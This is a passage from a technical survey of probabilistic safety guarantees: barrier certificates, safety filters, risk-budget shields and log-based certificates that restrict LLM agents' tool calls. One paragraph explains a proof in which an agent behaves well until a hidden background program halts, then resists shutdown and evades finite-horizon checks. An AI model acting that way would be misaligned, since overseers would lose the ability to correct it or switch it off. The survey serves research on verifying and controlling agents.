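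The main method uses a score v(x) that is zero or negative outside the safe region. From any state in the safe region, one step may reduce the score by at most a fixed proportion, which is 1% in the experiments. A positive score therefore stays positive after each step, so the system stays safe. The states with positive scores form the certified region.

If this condition held for every possible disturbance, the guarantee would be a worst-case one and would last forever. Often no such score exists, because one extreme gust rules it out. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in 2006, requires the condition only for the M sampled disturbances. If the score is a weighted sum of m fixed terms, then

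M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most ε. Here ε is the risk per step, not the risk over the whole horizon.

The formula resembles the one for the robot beside a ledge, where a clean log had to contain about ln(1/δ)/ε moves. The extra m is there because the same samples are used to fit the score and to test it. In a problem of this kind, at most m of the samples determine the best score, and the rest are tests it has passed. For a fourth-degree polynomial in two variables, m is 15. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 4,382 samples, whereas a score fixed in advance would need about 700.

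### From one step to a whole trajectory

Wu and colleagues first prove a weaker theorem with a different tool, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It guarantees that for each fixed state, with confidence 1 − δ, the next step is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Applying this pointwise guarantee to one state after another is not enough to cover a trajectory.

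Different data sets may give false bounds at different states. For example, suppose there are 1,000 states, δ = 0.001, and each state's bound is false for a different 0.1% of the possible data sets. At any one state chosen in advance, the bound holds with 99.9% confidence. But every data set gives a false bound at one state, and a trajectory that visits all 1,000 states will pass through it.

A guarantee for a trajectory must be uniform, meaning that with probability 1 − δ the bound holds at all states at once. The scenario approach provides such a guarantee if a disturbance passes only when the score condition holds at every safe state. The theorem then limits the probability that a new disturbance violates the condition at one or more safe states. This version also needs fewer samples here than the VC formula, which would require about 66,000 for the same ε, δ and polynomial but applies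 to a wider range of scores.

The guarantee over K steps follows by multiplication. Suppose the samples were not misleading. Wherever the system is in the certified region, the next disturbance keeps it there with probability at least 1 − ε. Each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones, so the probability of staying in the region for K steps is at least

(1 − ε)^K

For ε = 0.01 and K = 20, this is 0.82. The guarantee uses δ only once, because the same event covers every step, but the lower bound on the probability of safety is multiplied by 1 − ε each time the system moves. Guaranteeing 99% safety over 100 steps would require an ε of about 0.0001, which takes about 436,000 samples for the 15-term polynomial.

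Wu and colleagues compared several values of ε with a worst-case method in their first example, a simulated two-variable system. The sampled results below all hold with 99.9% confidence. The bounds for 5 and 100 steps follow from the formula.

| Method | Safe for 5 steps, at least | Safe for 100 steps, at least | Share of the safe region certified | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 3% | about 0% | 86% | 3.5 s |
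| ε = 0.1 | 59% | 0.003% | 69% | 9.6 s |
| ε = 0.01 | 95% | 37% | 65% | 463 s |
| Worst case | 100% | 100% | 45% | 3.8 s |

The worst-case method needed an eighth-degree polynomial to find any region, and it had to know the range of possible disturbances. Where it works, it is a strong choice over long horizons, because moving from ε = 0.01 to the worst case shrinks the certified region by less than a third and the guarantee no longer weakens with time. In a second example, a model of predators and prey, the worst-case method certified nothing, while the sampled method certified about 73% of the safe region at ε = 0.1. In a third, a model of a jet engine, both methods failed, and the sampled method certified no states even at ε = 0.99.

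For such cases Wu and colleagues return to the stochastic barrier function. They replace the unknown average of B after one step with the average over the samples, plus an allowance τ for sampling error. This produced results for the jet engine, but the guarantee is pointwise and covers only one step. In a piecewise linear system with an additive disturbance, however, the sampling error is the same at every state and a guarantee over several steps is possible.

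They report that the results come close to those with a known distribution. This is true over one step, but the allowance would matter much more over many steps. In the first example, c was 0.0107 with samples and 0.0007 with the known distribution, and nearly all of the difference is the allowance of τ = 0.01. Even from a start with B = 0, a bound of cT would become vacuous after 94 steps with the larger value and after about 1,400 with the smaller. Halving τ takes four times as many samples, and by their formula τ = 0.01 already required more than 8.8 million in this example.

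### Escaping the decay

Some systems can stay safe forever despite random disturbances. A marble in a deep bowl may be knocked every second, but if no knock is strong enough to lift it over the rim, its risk of falling out does not build up. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, some state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of.

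A system that starts in such a set never leaves it, which proves one direction. For the other, let m be the highest chance of staying safe forever from any state, and suppose m is positive. A state's chance is the average of the chances at the states that may come next. At a state whose chance is m, this average is m and no value in it exceeds m, so the next state almost surely has chance m too. The system therefore stays among states with chance m with probability 1, so m equals 1. If the dynamics are continuous and disturbances close to any value in the possible range can occur, then no disturbance in that range can move the system out of this set.

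The method built on this theorem has two parts. The first finds a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of disturbances, without using any samples. The second uses samples to show that the system will probably reach this set from other states before it becomes unsafe. The second part requires the score to grow by at least a fixed factor, say 1.1, at every step outside the set. The score also has a maximum. If it starts at a quarter of that maximum, 15 steps of such growth would take it past the maximum, so the system must reach the invariant set within 15 steps.

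Each of those steps succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and there is no risk after the system reaches the invariant set. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K, where K is the number of steps needed to reach that set. With ε = 0.03 and K = 15, this lower bound is about 63%.

In the simplest example, the safe region is a disc, and each step multiplies the system's distance r from the centre by 0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d. The disturbance d can be anything from −1 to 1 but is usually within 0.1 of zero. A disturbance of 1 moves the system outwards when r² exceeds 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set covers 10% of the disc. A typical disturbance roughly halves the distance. From a point at r = 0.45, just outside the invariant set, the method guarantees safety forever with probability at least 94%, but the finite-time guarantee with the same ε falls to about 5%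 by step 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the infinite-time method on nine simulated systems with ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence. Four of them, with results averaged over three runs, show the range:

| System | In the robust invariant set | Certified safe forever with probability at least 80% | Certified with any bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking disc | 10% | 43% | 86% |
| Predators and prey | 67% | 89% | 92% |
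| Nonlinear oscillator | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| Six-variable system | 6.5% | 19% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the safe region. Some bounds in the last column are weak, although that column looks the most impressive. In the six-variable system, the method certifies the whole region, but the guaranteed probability is below 50% for more than a quarter of it.

The tests used between 1,194 and 2,394 samples, plus a separate set of the same size to prepare the calculation. To check a polynomial condition at infinitely many states, the software searches for auxiliary polynomials that prove it holds. Wu and colleagues use the separate set to choose the auxiliary polynomials in the sampled conditions, so these do not count as extra terms fitted to the main samples. The finite-time work appears to fit them to the main samples without counting them in m. If so, its sample sizes may be too small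 for its theorem.

Simulations of the predator–prey system suggest that the bounds are cautious. From 100,000 sampled states, the score condition held at the next step more than 99.6% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 97%. Over 1,000 steps, the share of safe runs also exceeded the certified probability.

All of this depends on knowing the dynamics exactly and on disturbances being independent, with a distribution that never changes. Real gusts often come in clusters, so they are not independent. The most demanding assumption is that the designer knows a bounded range containing every possible disturbance, because the invariant set is safe only against disturbances within that range, and the samples are not used to check it. Suppose that one step in 10,000 brings a gust outside the range, strong enough to carry the system straight out of the safe region. The chance of surviving 10,000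 steps is then at most 37%, and it keeps falling with more steps. A set of 1,528 samples, the number used for the disc, would contain no such gust 86% of the time.

### When no checker can look ahead forever

A finite horizon can also be necessary for a reason unrelated to the chance of failure accumulating over time. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies agents meant to accept human correction, including being switched off. If an attacker rewrites such an agent's program, its owner would want to know whether the modified agent will ever break the safety requirement. Nayebi proves that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible modified agent.

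The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, we can build an agent that behaves perfectly while it runs Q in the background, then resists shutdown as soon as Q stops. This agent breaks the requirement if and only if Q stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether such agents break the requirement would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

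The result concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular design. The robust invariant sets provide such proofs for systems whose dynamics are simple enough to analyse. For an agent with no such structure, Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised algorithm can answer the question over a bounded horizon, with a small chance of error. This is possible basically because a checker can run the agent for T steps and watch. If the agent or its environment behaves randomly, the checker can repeat the run, and 299 independent runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the risk over T steps is at most 1%. The runs don't cover later steps, so an agent whose background program stops at step T + 1 would pass them all.

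## Known models: worst-case filters and probabilistic shields

The methods for random dynamics needed samples because the designer did not know the distribution of the disturbances. If the designer knows the possible results of each action and their probabilities, the guarantee needs no δ. The designer still has to decide how much risk to accept. A worst-case filter keeps the probability of failure at zero. A probabilistic shield restricts the agent so that the total probability of failure stays within a fixed limit, such as at most 5% per run.

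### A failure probability of exactly zero

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a safety-critical MDP, in which the agent maximises its reward subject to

Pr( s_t ∉ U for every t ) = 1

They call this categorical avoidance of failure, as opposed to avoidance with high probability.

To meet this requirement, the agent has to avoid more than the unsafe set U. Suppose a car can lower its speed by at most one cell per step before each move. Braking from speed 3, it covers two cells, then one, and then stops. If there are only two free cells between it and a wall, its next move is still safe, but it is certain to hit the wall.

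The filter therefore works with a smaller set, Ω*, which is the largest set of safe states in which the agent always has at least one action whose possible results are all in the set. For a model with finitely many states, a computer can find Ω* by elimination. It removes the unsafe states, then repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The robust invariant sets of the previous section apply the same idea to systems that have no choice of action.

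A perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues use the term, leaves an action unchanged if all its possible results are in Ω*, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition. At speed 3 with three free cells ahead, the filter allows only braking. With this filter, an agent that starts in Ω* stays there forever, however bad its policy, so the guarantee also covers the earliest stages of training.

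Oh and colleagues prove that, starting outside Ω*, no policy that chooses actions based on the current state can stay safe forever with probability 1. If such a policy existed, the states from which it is safe would form a set that the agent never has to leave. Adding them to Ω* would give a larger set with the same property, but Ω* is already the largest.

### Why the filter costs no long-run performance

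Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. Engineers have often suspected that a filter hinders learning, and earlier studies reported that some agents kept attempting unsafe actions and triggering overrides, which made their behaviour jerky.

Suppose the car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and the filter replaces acceleration with braking because a wall is near. The learner can still choose any of the three actions, but the only possible results are those of the two safe ones, so its best choice is as good as the best safe action. Since this is true in every state, the best policy in the filtered environment earns as much as the best policy that never fails. Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards and fixed dynamics also converge here, provided that they still explore enough with the filter in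 place.

The theorem's benchmark is the best policy that never fails. A policy that takes risks may earn more, and the theorem does not cover that difference or how long learning takes. The filter also has to stay in place after training, because an agent has no reason to avoid accelerating if the filter always replaced acceleration with braking. If the filter is safe but stricter than necessary, the agent may miss better policies that would also have been safe.

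The last condition is hard to meet. Exact methods for finding Ω* work in up to about six continuous dimensions, but the two car tasks that Oh and colleagues took from Safety-Gymnasium have 40 and 72. They therefore trained a neural network with a safety policy that steers the car away from danger, and built two approximate filters around it. One relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. A stopped car stays safe in these tasks because the obstacles don't move.

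The simulation filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter that relied on the network's estimate had some, but fewer than the two standard algorithms had without a filter. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered algorithms. On the task of driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the agent with the simulation filter earned clearly more. Oh and colleagues suggest that it learned faster because it wasted no time on crashes. Neither filter meets their definition of perfect, so the rewards do not follow from the theorem. The simulation filter's safety guarantee depends on the simulator predicting the car's motion correctly.

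### When no such set exists

The theorem assumes that Ω* is not empty and that every training episode starts inside it. Unbounded noise rules this out. Suppose that at each step a gust pushes a robot a random distance, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A bell curve gives every distance some probability, so one gust could carry the robot over a ledge from any position. For a robot 1 metre from the ledge, the chance is about one in 10²³, but Ω* requires every possible result to be safe, so no position qualifies and Ω* is empty.

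The designer can avoid this by declaring that no gust pushes the robot more than, say, 50 centimetres. If the robot can correct for pushes of that size, Ω* exists again. As with the robust invariant sets, the guarantee lasts only until a gust exceeds the declared limit. Under the original bell curve, the chance of at least one such gust towards the ledge is 0.03% over 1,000 steps and about 25% over a million.

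Bounded noise can have the same effect. In one of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' test environments, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid has to get past a field of lava. Each move has a 4% chance of going in one of the other three directions. Whatever the agent does, a run of these slips could carry it from its start into the lava. The start is therefore outside Ω*, and a designer who requires zero risk can't let the agent set off.

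### A risk budget that travels with the agent

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this task with a limit of 1% on the probability of ever entering the lava. Their shield attaches a number q to the current state, which is the risk the agent may still run from there. Whenever the agent chooses an action a, it also declares a budget α(s′) for each state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts the choice only if

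Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q  and  α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

where the sum runs over the possible next states. β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s′. In an unsafe state β is 1, so the agent has to count such a state at its full cost.

Suppose the budget is 5% and an action has a 2% chance of immediate failure. The other 98% of the time the agent survives and continues with some budget α. The first condition becomes

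0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × α ≤ 0.05

so α can be at most 0.03/0.98, or about 3.06%. This is slightly more than the 3% left by simple subtraction, because only 98% of runs get to use it.

If the agent takes another action with the same risk, its budget falls to 1.08%, which is too little for a third. This is correct, because two such actions fail 3.96% of the time and three fail 5.88% of the time, which is over the 5% limit. If the agent also has a risk-free action, it can still use the remaining budget by randomising, taking the 2% risk with a probability of 54%, which brings the total to 5%.

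The agent can also divide its risk budget unevenly. If the surviving 98% consists of two equally likely states, one beside a useful but risky shortcut and the other in open ground, it may allocate a budget of 6.1% to the first and none to the second.

The shield's guarantee covers all time because the budget acts as a barrier function with c = 0, so the risk is at most the starting budget. That budget must be at least the value of β at the start. If every step carries an unavoidable risk, as in the decay examples of the previous section, β is 1 over unlimited time, so the starting budget can't be below 1. In the tests, every episode ended within 1,000 steps.

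The usual method for computing β, value iteration, approaches the lowest achievable risk from below, so stopping it early makes states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound. They also prove a counterpart to the result of Oh and colleagues, showing that if β is exact, the best policy behind the shield achieves as much reward as the best policy that keeps the risk within the limit.

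In tests, the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training on all six tasks. In the lava tasks, they found the way across a bridge or around the field and earned nearly the full reward, though they learned more slowly than an unshielded agent that walked straight through the lava. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 states, was manageable because the shield only needs a model of what matters for safety and could ignore the coins. Two standard methods with expected-cost limits also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned good rewards on every task.

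### Why a fixed limit at each state is not enough

A simpler shield would drop the budget and block any action that looks too risky in the current state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) shows with a small example that such a shield does not always limit the risk of the whole run.

In the example, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can either continue safely or take an action with a 10% chance of failure. The third carries an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure over the whole run is 20%. The agent fails with probability 10% if it takes neither risky action, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both.

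Suppose a shield blocks an action only if the lowest achievable risk after choosing it exceeds 20%. In the first state, the risky action gives 19%, so the shield allows it. In the second state, the shield calculates the risk afresh, gets 19% again, and allows the risky action there too. An agent that takes both actions exceeds the limit. Lowering the threshold below 19% would block both, although either one alone is acceptable.

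The budget avoids this problem because it records past risk. An agent that starts with a budget of 20% has at most 11.1% left after the first risky action. The second needs 19%, so the shield blocks it.

Some existing shields instead compare risks by ratio, blocking an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of two, both actions in the example pass again, since each raises the risk from 10% to 19%. Heck and colleagues call these δ-shields, but their δ is a tolerance, not a failure parameter. If the lowest achievable risk is zero, any positive risk is an infinite increase, so the shield blocks everything that a zero-risk shield would.

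### No shield can allow every safe policy

When the allowed probability of failure is zero, a shield can be safe without interfering with any safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For example, say the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B, each with a lever that causes certain failure. A policy that pulls the lever in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that pulls it in both always fails. When an agent in room A reaches for the lever, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room B. Blocking the lever may therefore interfere with a safe policy, while allowing it in both rooms would permit the policy that always fails.

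The budget method deals with this by making the agent declare in advance how much risk it will take in each room, which requires training the agent together with the shield. Heck and colleagues want shields that work with any existing policy, which requires a trade-off.

| Shield | How it decides | Keeps the limit? | How much it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | allows only the actions with the lowest achievable risk | yes | often very little |
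| Optimistic | assumes the safest choices in situations that did not arise | not always | every safe policy |
| Pessimistic | assumes the riskiest choices in situations that did not arise | yes | the same as classical in tests |
| Saturated | allows a set of policies that cannot grow without breaking the limit | yes | more than pessimistic, but there is no general way to compute it |
| Constructed | adds the agent's own choices one by one if the total risk stays within the limit | yes | approaches a saturated shield |

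The constructed shields can use a log of what the agent has tried to do. Unlike the logs behind a certificate for tool-using agents, this log doesn't have to record how the world behaves, because the model is already known. An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. Updating it during an episode would be unsafe. In the coin example, the shield would allow the lever in whichever room the agent entered, because that room alone contributes only a 50% chance of failure, and the agent would then fail every time.

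Heck and colleagues tested the shields on simulated agents. The table shows two tasks, a drone delivery and a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Both have a limit of 20% and use an agent that had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. The fixed-tolerance shield allows the lowest achievable risk to rise by a set amount at each choice. The memoryless shield is a constructed shield that ignores how the agent reached its current state.

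| Shield | Corridor: risk | Corridor: actions allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 2% | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed tolerance | 12.5% | 74% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Constructed online | 12.5% | 94% | 16.0% | 54% |
| Constructed from a log | 12.5% | 97% | 20.0% | 66% |
| Memoryless | 12.5% | 74% | 5.4% | 24% |

In the corridor, the agent was already within the limit without a shield, yet the classical shield blocked 98% of its actions. In the drone task, the fixed-tolerance shield allowed every action and exceeded the limit. The constructed shields did well on both tasks, but they don't always allow the most actions. For a drone that moved at random, the fixed-tolerance shield allowed 84% of actions at a risk of about 5%, while the shield built from a log allowed only 72%. The fixed-tolerance shield stayed within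 the 20% limit there by luck, since its rule doesn't ensure that limit.

### When the agent has to learn the dynamics

All of these methods start from a correct model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns part of the model instead, which brings back the failure parameter δ. The designer does not need to know how the system moves, but must assume that its motion is Lipschitz continuous (nearby states and actions have similar results), that disturbances stay within a known range, and that sensor noise is normally distributed with known variance. The designer must also supply a simple backup policy and a set of safe states that the system never leaves under this policy.

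The agent starts in that set and may leave it if it can probably get back. Before each action, the shield uses a Gaussian process to predict where the system would go if the agent took the action and the backup policy then controlled it for N steps. The action passes if the predicted region stays safe and ends inside the backup policy's set. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, following the recovery that the shield checked one step earlier. If each check may be wrong with probability ε_t, these risks add up as they do in *RECREG*:

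Pr(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T)

This lower bound holds with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the Gaussian process is badly calibrated. It also requires the predicted positions to follow a bell curve closely, which Goodall and Belardinelli checked in simulations but did not prove. The shield also appears to size the region for each predicted step as if ε_t applied to that step alone, although the whole recovery has to succeed. If so, the probability that a check is wrong could be roughly N times ε_t.

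In tests on ten simulated tasks, every shielded agent was completely safe at the end of training, though there were violations early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to be well calibrated. The lower bounds on safety were between 90% and 99%. Goodall and Belardinelli say they used ε_t = 10⁻⁵, but the bounds fit 10⁻⁴ better. For example, 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁴ give the 90% they list for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot.

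The results depend heavily on the backup policy. On Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright only because of the backup policy. On a task that rewarded moving a cart at a target speed while balancing a pole, the shielded agent averaged 31 points. An unshielded agent with an expected-cost limit averaged 152 and was safe 98% of the time.

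### Zero risk or a small one

Oh and colleagues argue that some failures are unacceptable at any probability. Engineers often specify the conditions under which a vehicle must never suffer a certain kind of failure, and a limit that permits some violations doesn't fit such a specification. Oh and colleagues mainly criticise expected-cost limits, but part of their argument also applies to probabilistic shields. An agent that maximises reward within a 1% limit will take the full 1% risk whenever doing so increases its reward, so a million runs may contain 10,000 catastrophes without breaking the guarantee.

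A worst-case filter also requires less information about the world, because Ω* depends only on which results are possible, while a probabilistic shield depends on their exact probabilities. If the 2% risk in the budget example is really 4%, the agent still carries 3.06% risk into the surviving branch, so its total risk is 6.9% instead of 5%.

The other side replies that zero probability of failure is often unattainable or useless. Ω* may be empty or may exclude the start, as on the lava grid. Even where zero is attainable, users will be tempted to switch off a filter that blocks 98% of an acceptably safe agent's actions. Requiring zero also doesn't help in choosing between imperfect options, because outside Ω*, a policy that fails once in a billion runs and one that fails every other run both violate the requirement.

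## A certificate for tool-using agents, computed from logs

A company that runs a software agent rarely knows the probability that a tool call will go wrong, so it can't use a shield that needs those probabilities. But it does have logs of past runs, and Baheri and Wei use such logs to compute a certificate, which is an upper bound on the risk for every agent behind the same shield. The company can then replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

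Few methods for language-model agents come with a bound on probability. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) includes only one study of probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which works differently. *ProbGuard* learns from past runs how an agent tends to behave and interrupts the agent when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In household tasks, this cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of task completion. But the predictions describe the agent that produced the runs, so an agent with a new language model needs new predictions.

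### From a transcript to a few facts

A language model chooses its next call from the whole transcript, which contains every prompt, call and reply so far. Hardly any transcript occurs twice, so we cannot estimate from logs how often a call made after a given transcript leads to harm. Baheri and Wei therefore reduce the transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has write permission, whether it is in a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has run. Four such facts give at most 16 states. They also group the possible calls into a short list of actions, separating calls by their arguments only where the arguments matter for safety. One action, HALT, ends the run and hands over to a human.

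The proof then needs four assumptions:

- Given the current facts and the call, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that has entered an unsafe state stays there.
- From any state that is not already unsafe, the agent can stop safely by calling HALT.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.

The third assumption can fail if stopping halfway does damage, as it might during a database migration. The fourth is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file no matter who sends the command. It is doubtful for calls that send messages to people, because the reply may depend on how persuasively the agent writes. The first assumption is the hardest to meet, since the designer has to think of every fact that matters.

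The designer also has to list the possible results of each call in each state. Extra entries only make the certificate looser, but a missing one invalidates it, because the calculation gives that result a probability of zero. Logs can't fully replace the list, since a result that never occurred may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that every possible result has at least a known minimum probability, and collect samples until they would almost certainly have seen them all.

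### A fixed number of samples for each call

The logs give the frequency of each result for each state–action pair. These frequencies can be biased because an agent decides which calls to make partly based on earlier results. Suppose a tool works half the time and an agent calls it a second time only if the first call fails. Half of the logs will show one success in one call, a quarter will show one success in two calls, and a quarter will show no successes in two calls. The average success rate per log is then 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

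To avoid this, Baheri and Wei choose a number n₀ for each pair before looking at any log, and use only the first n₀ results. If a pair has fewer than n₀ results, they assume nothing about it beyond the list of possible outcomes. With n₀ = 1 in the example, the average success rate is 50% again. The proof works because whether a result will be among the first n₀ is settled before that result occurs.

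Choosing n₀ after seeing the counts would bring the bias back. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a similar error in most earlier work on verifying such models from samples. Those algorithms compute a confidence interval, collect more data if it is too wide and compute another, treating each interval as if it were the only one. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which stay valid at every sample size at once. Their software needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. For logs that already exist, Baheri and Wei recommend either a confidence sequence or a separate data set.

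### How wrong the frequencies can be

Baheri and Wei measure the distance between two probability distributions by adding up the absolute differences between them. If one distribution gives two results 84% and 16%, and another gives them 76% and 24%, the distance is 0.16. The confidence set for a pair contains every distribution over the listed results that lies within a distance β of the observed frequencies, where

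β = √( (2/n₀) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible results and R is the number of state–action pairs.

This formula comes from a union bound. If the true distribution is at a distance η from the frequencies, then some group of results has a total probability that is off by η/2. For any one group, an error this large has probability at most e^(−n₀η²/2). Each of the R pairs has 2^k − 2 groups, excluding the empty group and the group of all results. Multiplying the bound for one group by R(2^k − 2), setting the product equal to δ, and solving for η gives β.

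The main experiment used a grid of 7 × 7 cells with a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, where each move had a 16% chance of slipping. It had 200 pairs, with 672 samples for each and δ = 0.05. If a move has two possible results, then

β = √( (2/672) · ln( 2 · 200 / 0.05 ) ) ≈ 0.16

Probability equal to half of this distance, or 8 percentage points, can move from one result to the other. An observed slip rate of 16% is therefore compatible with any true rate from 8% to 24%. If the designer had listed every cell as a possible result of every move, β would have been about twice as large.

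Dividing δ evenly in this way is standard practice, according to *What Are the Odds?* (2024). But the inequality is loose for rare events, as it was for the robot's log. After 672 calls without a failure, the set still allows a failure rate of 8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) use, would put the limit below 1.5%.

### The worst call and the worst model

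Let V_k(s) be the certified bound on the risk over k more calls from state s. With no calls left, V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Every unsafe state keeps the value 1, and the state after HALT keeps the value 0. For any other state,

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a, max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for the pair and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This calculation is known as robust value iteration. At each step it assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous permitted call, and that the probabilities are the most dangerous ones the logs allow. To find these, a computer shifts as much probability as β permits from the least dangerous results to the most dangerous.

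A simplified case uses the numbers from the grid. Cell B is next to the unsafe block, and cell A is one move further away. In the logs, 16% of moves from A slipped to B, and 16% of attempts to move away from B slipped into the block. All other moves end at least two moves from the block. The highest slip rate compatible with the logs is 24%, so the worst-case risk from B with one call left is 24%. With two calls left, the worst-case risk from A is 24% of 24%, or 5.8%. If the observed frequencies were exact, the risk from A would be 2.6%.

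Suppose that the shield also permits the agent to move from B towards the block, and that this move succeeded in 84% of logged attempts. The worst compatible success rate is 92%, and the risk from A rises to 22%. Forbidding that move brings the risk back to 5.8%.

The calculation covers every combination of permitted calls over the whole run, so calls that each look acceptable can't together exceed the limit, as they did in Heck and colleagues' example. However, the shield doesn't keep a running risk budget. If either of two risky calls would be acceptable but not both, the shield has to forbid one in advance, unless the facts include which one the agent has made.

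To find a shield, Baheri and Wei start by permitting every call. If the bound at the start exceeds ε, an algorithm forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is low enough. It prioritizes forbidding calls that add a lot of risk and that a useful agent rarely makes, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The search always ends, because a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero.

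### The theorem and its proof

Let risk_k(π, s) be the probability that policy π reaches an unsafe state within k calls from state s. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs,

risk_k(π, s) ≤ V_k(s) for every state s, every k ≤ T and every policy π behind the shield

If the shield also satisfies V_T(s₀) ≤ ε at the start state s₀, then, with the same confidence, no policy it permits has more than probability ε of causing harm within T calls.

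The proof assumes that every confidence set contains its true distribution, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. It then uses induction on the number of calls left. With none left, the risk and the bound are equal. Suppose the bound holds for k − 1 calls. However the policy chooses its next call, the call is permitted and its result follows a distribution in the confidence set for that call. The risk is therefore no higher than the maximum over all permitted calls and all distributions in their sets, which is V_k(s). This also holds for a policy that chooses at random between permitted calls, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

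This is why it doesn't matter which language model is used. A model can use the entire transcript to decide which call to make, but under the first assumption the transcript affects what happens next only through that choice. The most harmful policy depends only on the current facts and the number of calls left, and the calculation covers it. Any shield restricts whatever agent is behind it, so Baheri and Wei don't present this as new. Their contribution is to obtain the guarantee from ordinary logs, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator, from which they can draw as many samples of each pair as they want.

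### Why a small δ is cheap

Reducing δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, increases β in the grid experiment only from 0.16 to 0.20. At a δ of one in a million, β would be only 0.24. δ has so little effect because it appears inside a logarithm under a square root. A very small δ is weak evidence of safety because it requires only a slightly larger β and covers only unlucky samples, not a missing fact or an incomplete list of results.

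In the proof, the gap between the certified and the true worst-case risk can grow by up to β with each call, so after T calls it is at most Tβ. Keeping this limit the same over a longer horizon therefore requires more samples, and the table shows how many each pair needs.

| Requirement | Samples per pair |
|---|---|
| Original experiment (δ = 0.05, T = 16) | 672 |
| δ a hundred times smaller | about 1,020 |
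| Horizon twice as long | about 2,690 |

The limit Tβ is crude. In the original experiment it was 2.6, while the actual gap was about 0.06. But a longer horizon also gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm, and more data can't reduce that part of the risk.

Poor coverage can be an even bigger problem. If a pair has 671 samples, one short of the 672 required, the calculation treats the call as untried and assumes that it always has its worst listed result. Logs from a competent agent may contain thousands of examples of the same few calls and none of the others, so collecting more of these logs won't help. This does no harm if the agent never needs the missing calls, but if it occasionally needs one, the shield may block it.

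### Tests on the grid

Baheri and Wei knew the true slip probabilities on the grid, so they could compare the certificate with the exact risk. The agent had to travel between opposite corners within 16 moves. Without a shield, the most harmful policy reached the unsafe block almost every time.

With the risk level set to 0.10 and a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes, the certified risk was 0.072 and the true worst-case risk was 0.009. In 40,000 simulated episodes, an agent that followed the most harmful permitted policy ended up in the block 1% of the time. The rate for both a competent agent and a random one was 0.000 to three decimal places.

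The certificate was valid but eight times too high, because it is computed using the worst compatible probabilities everywhere at once. For the same shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

Since δ concerns the random draw of the logs, one data set can't test it. Baheri and Wei therefore generated 100 data sets at each of two sizes and built a new shield from each.

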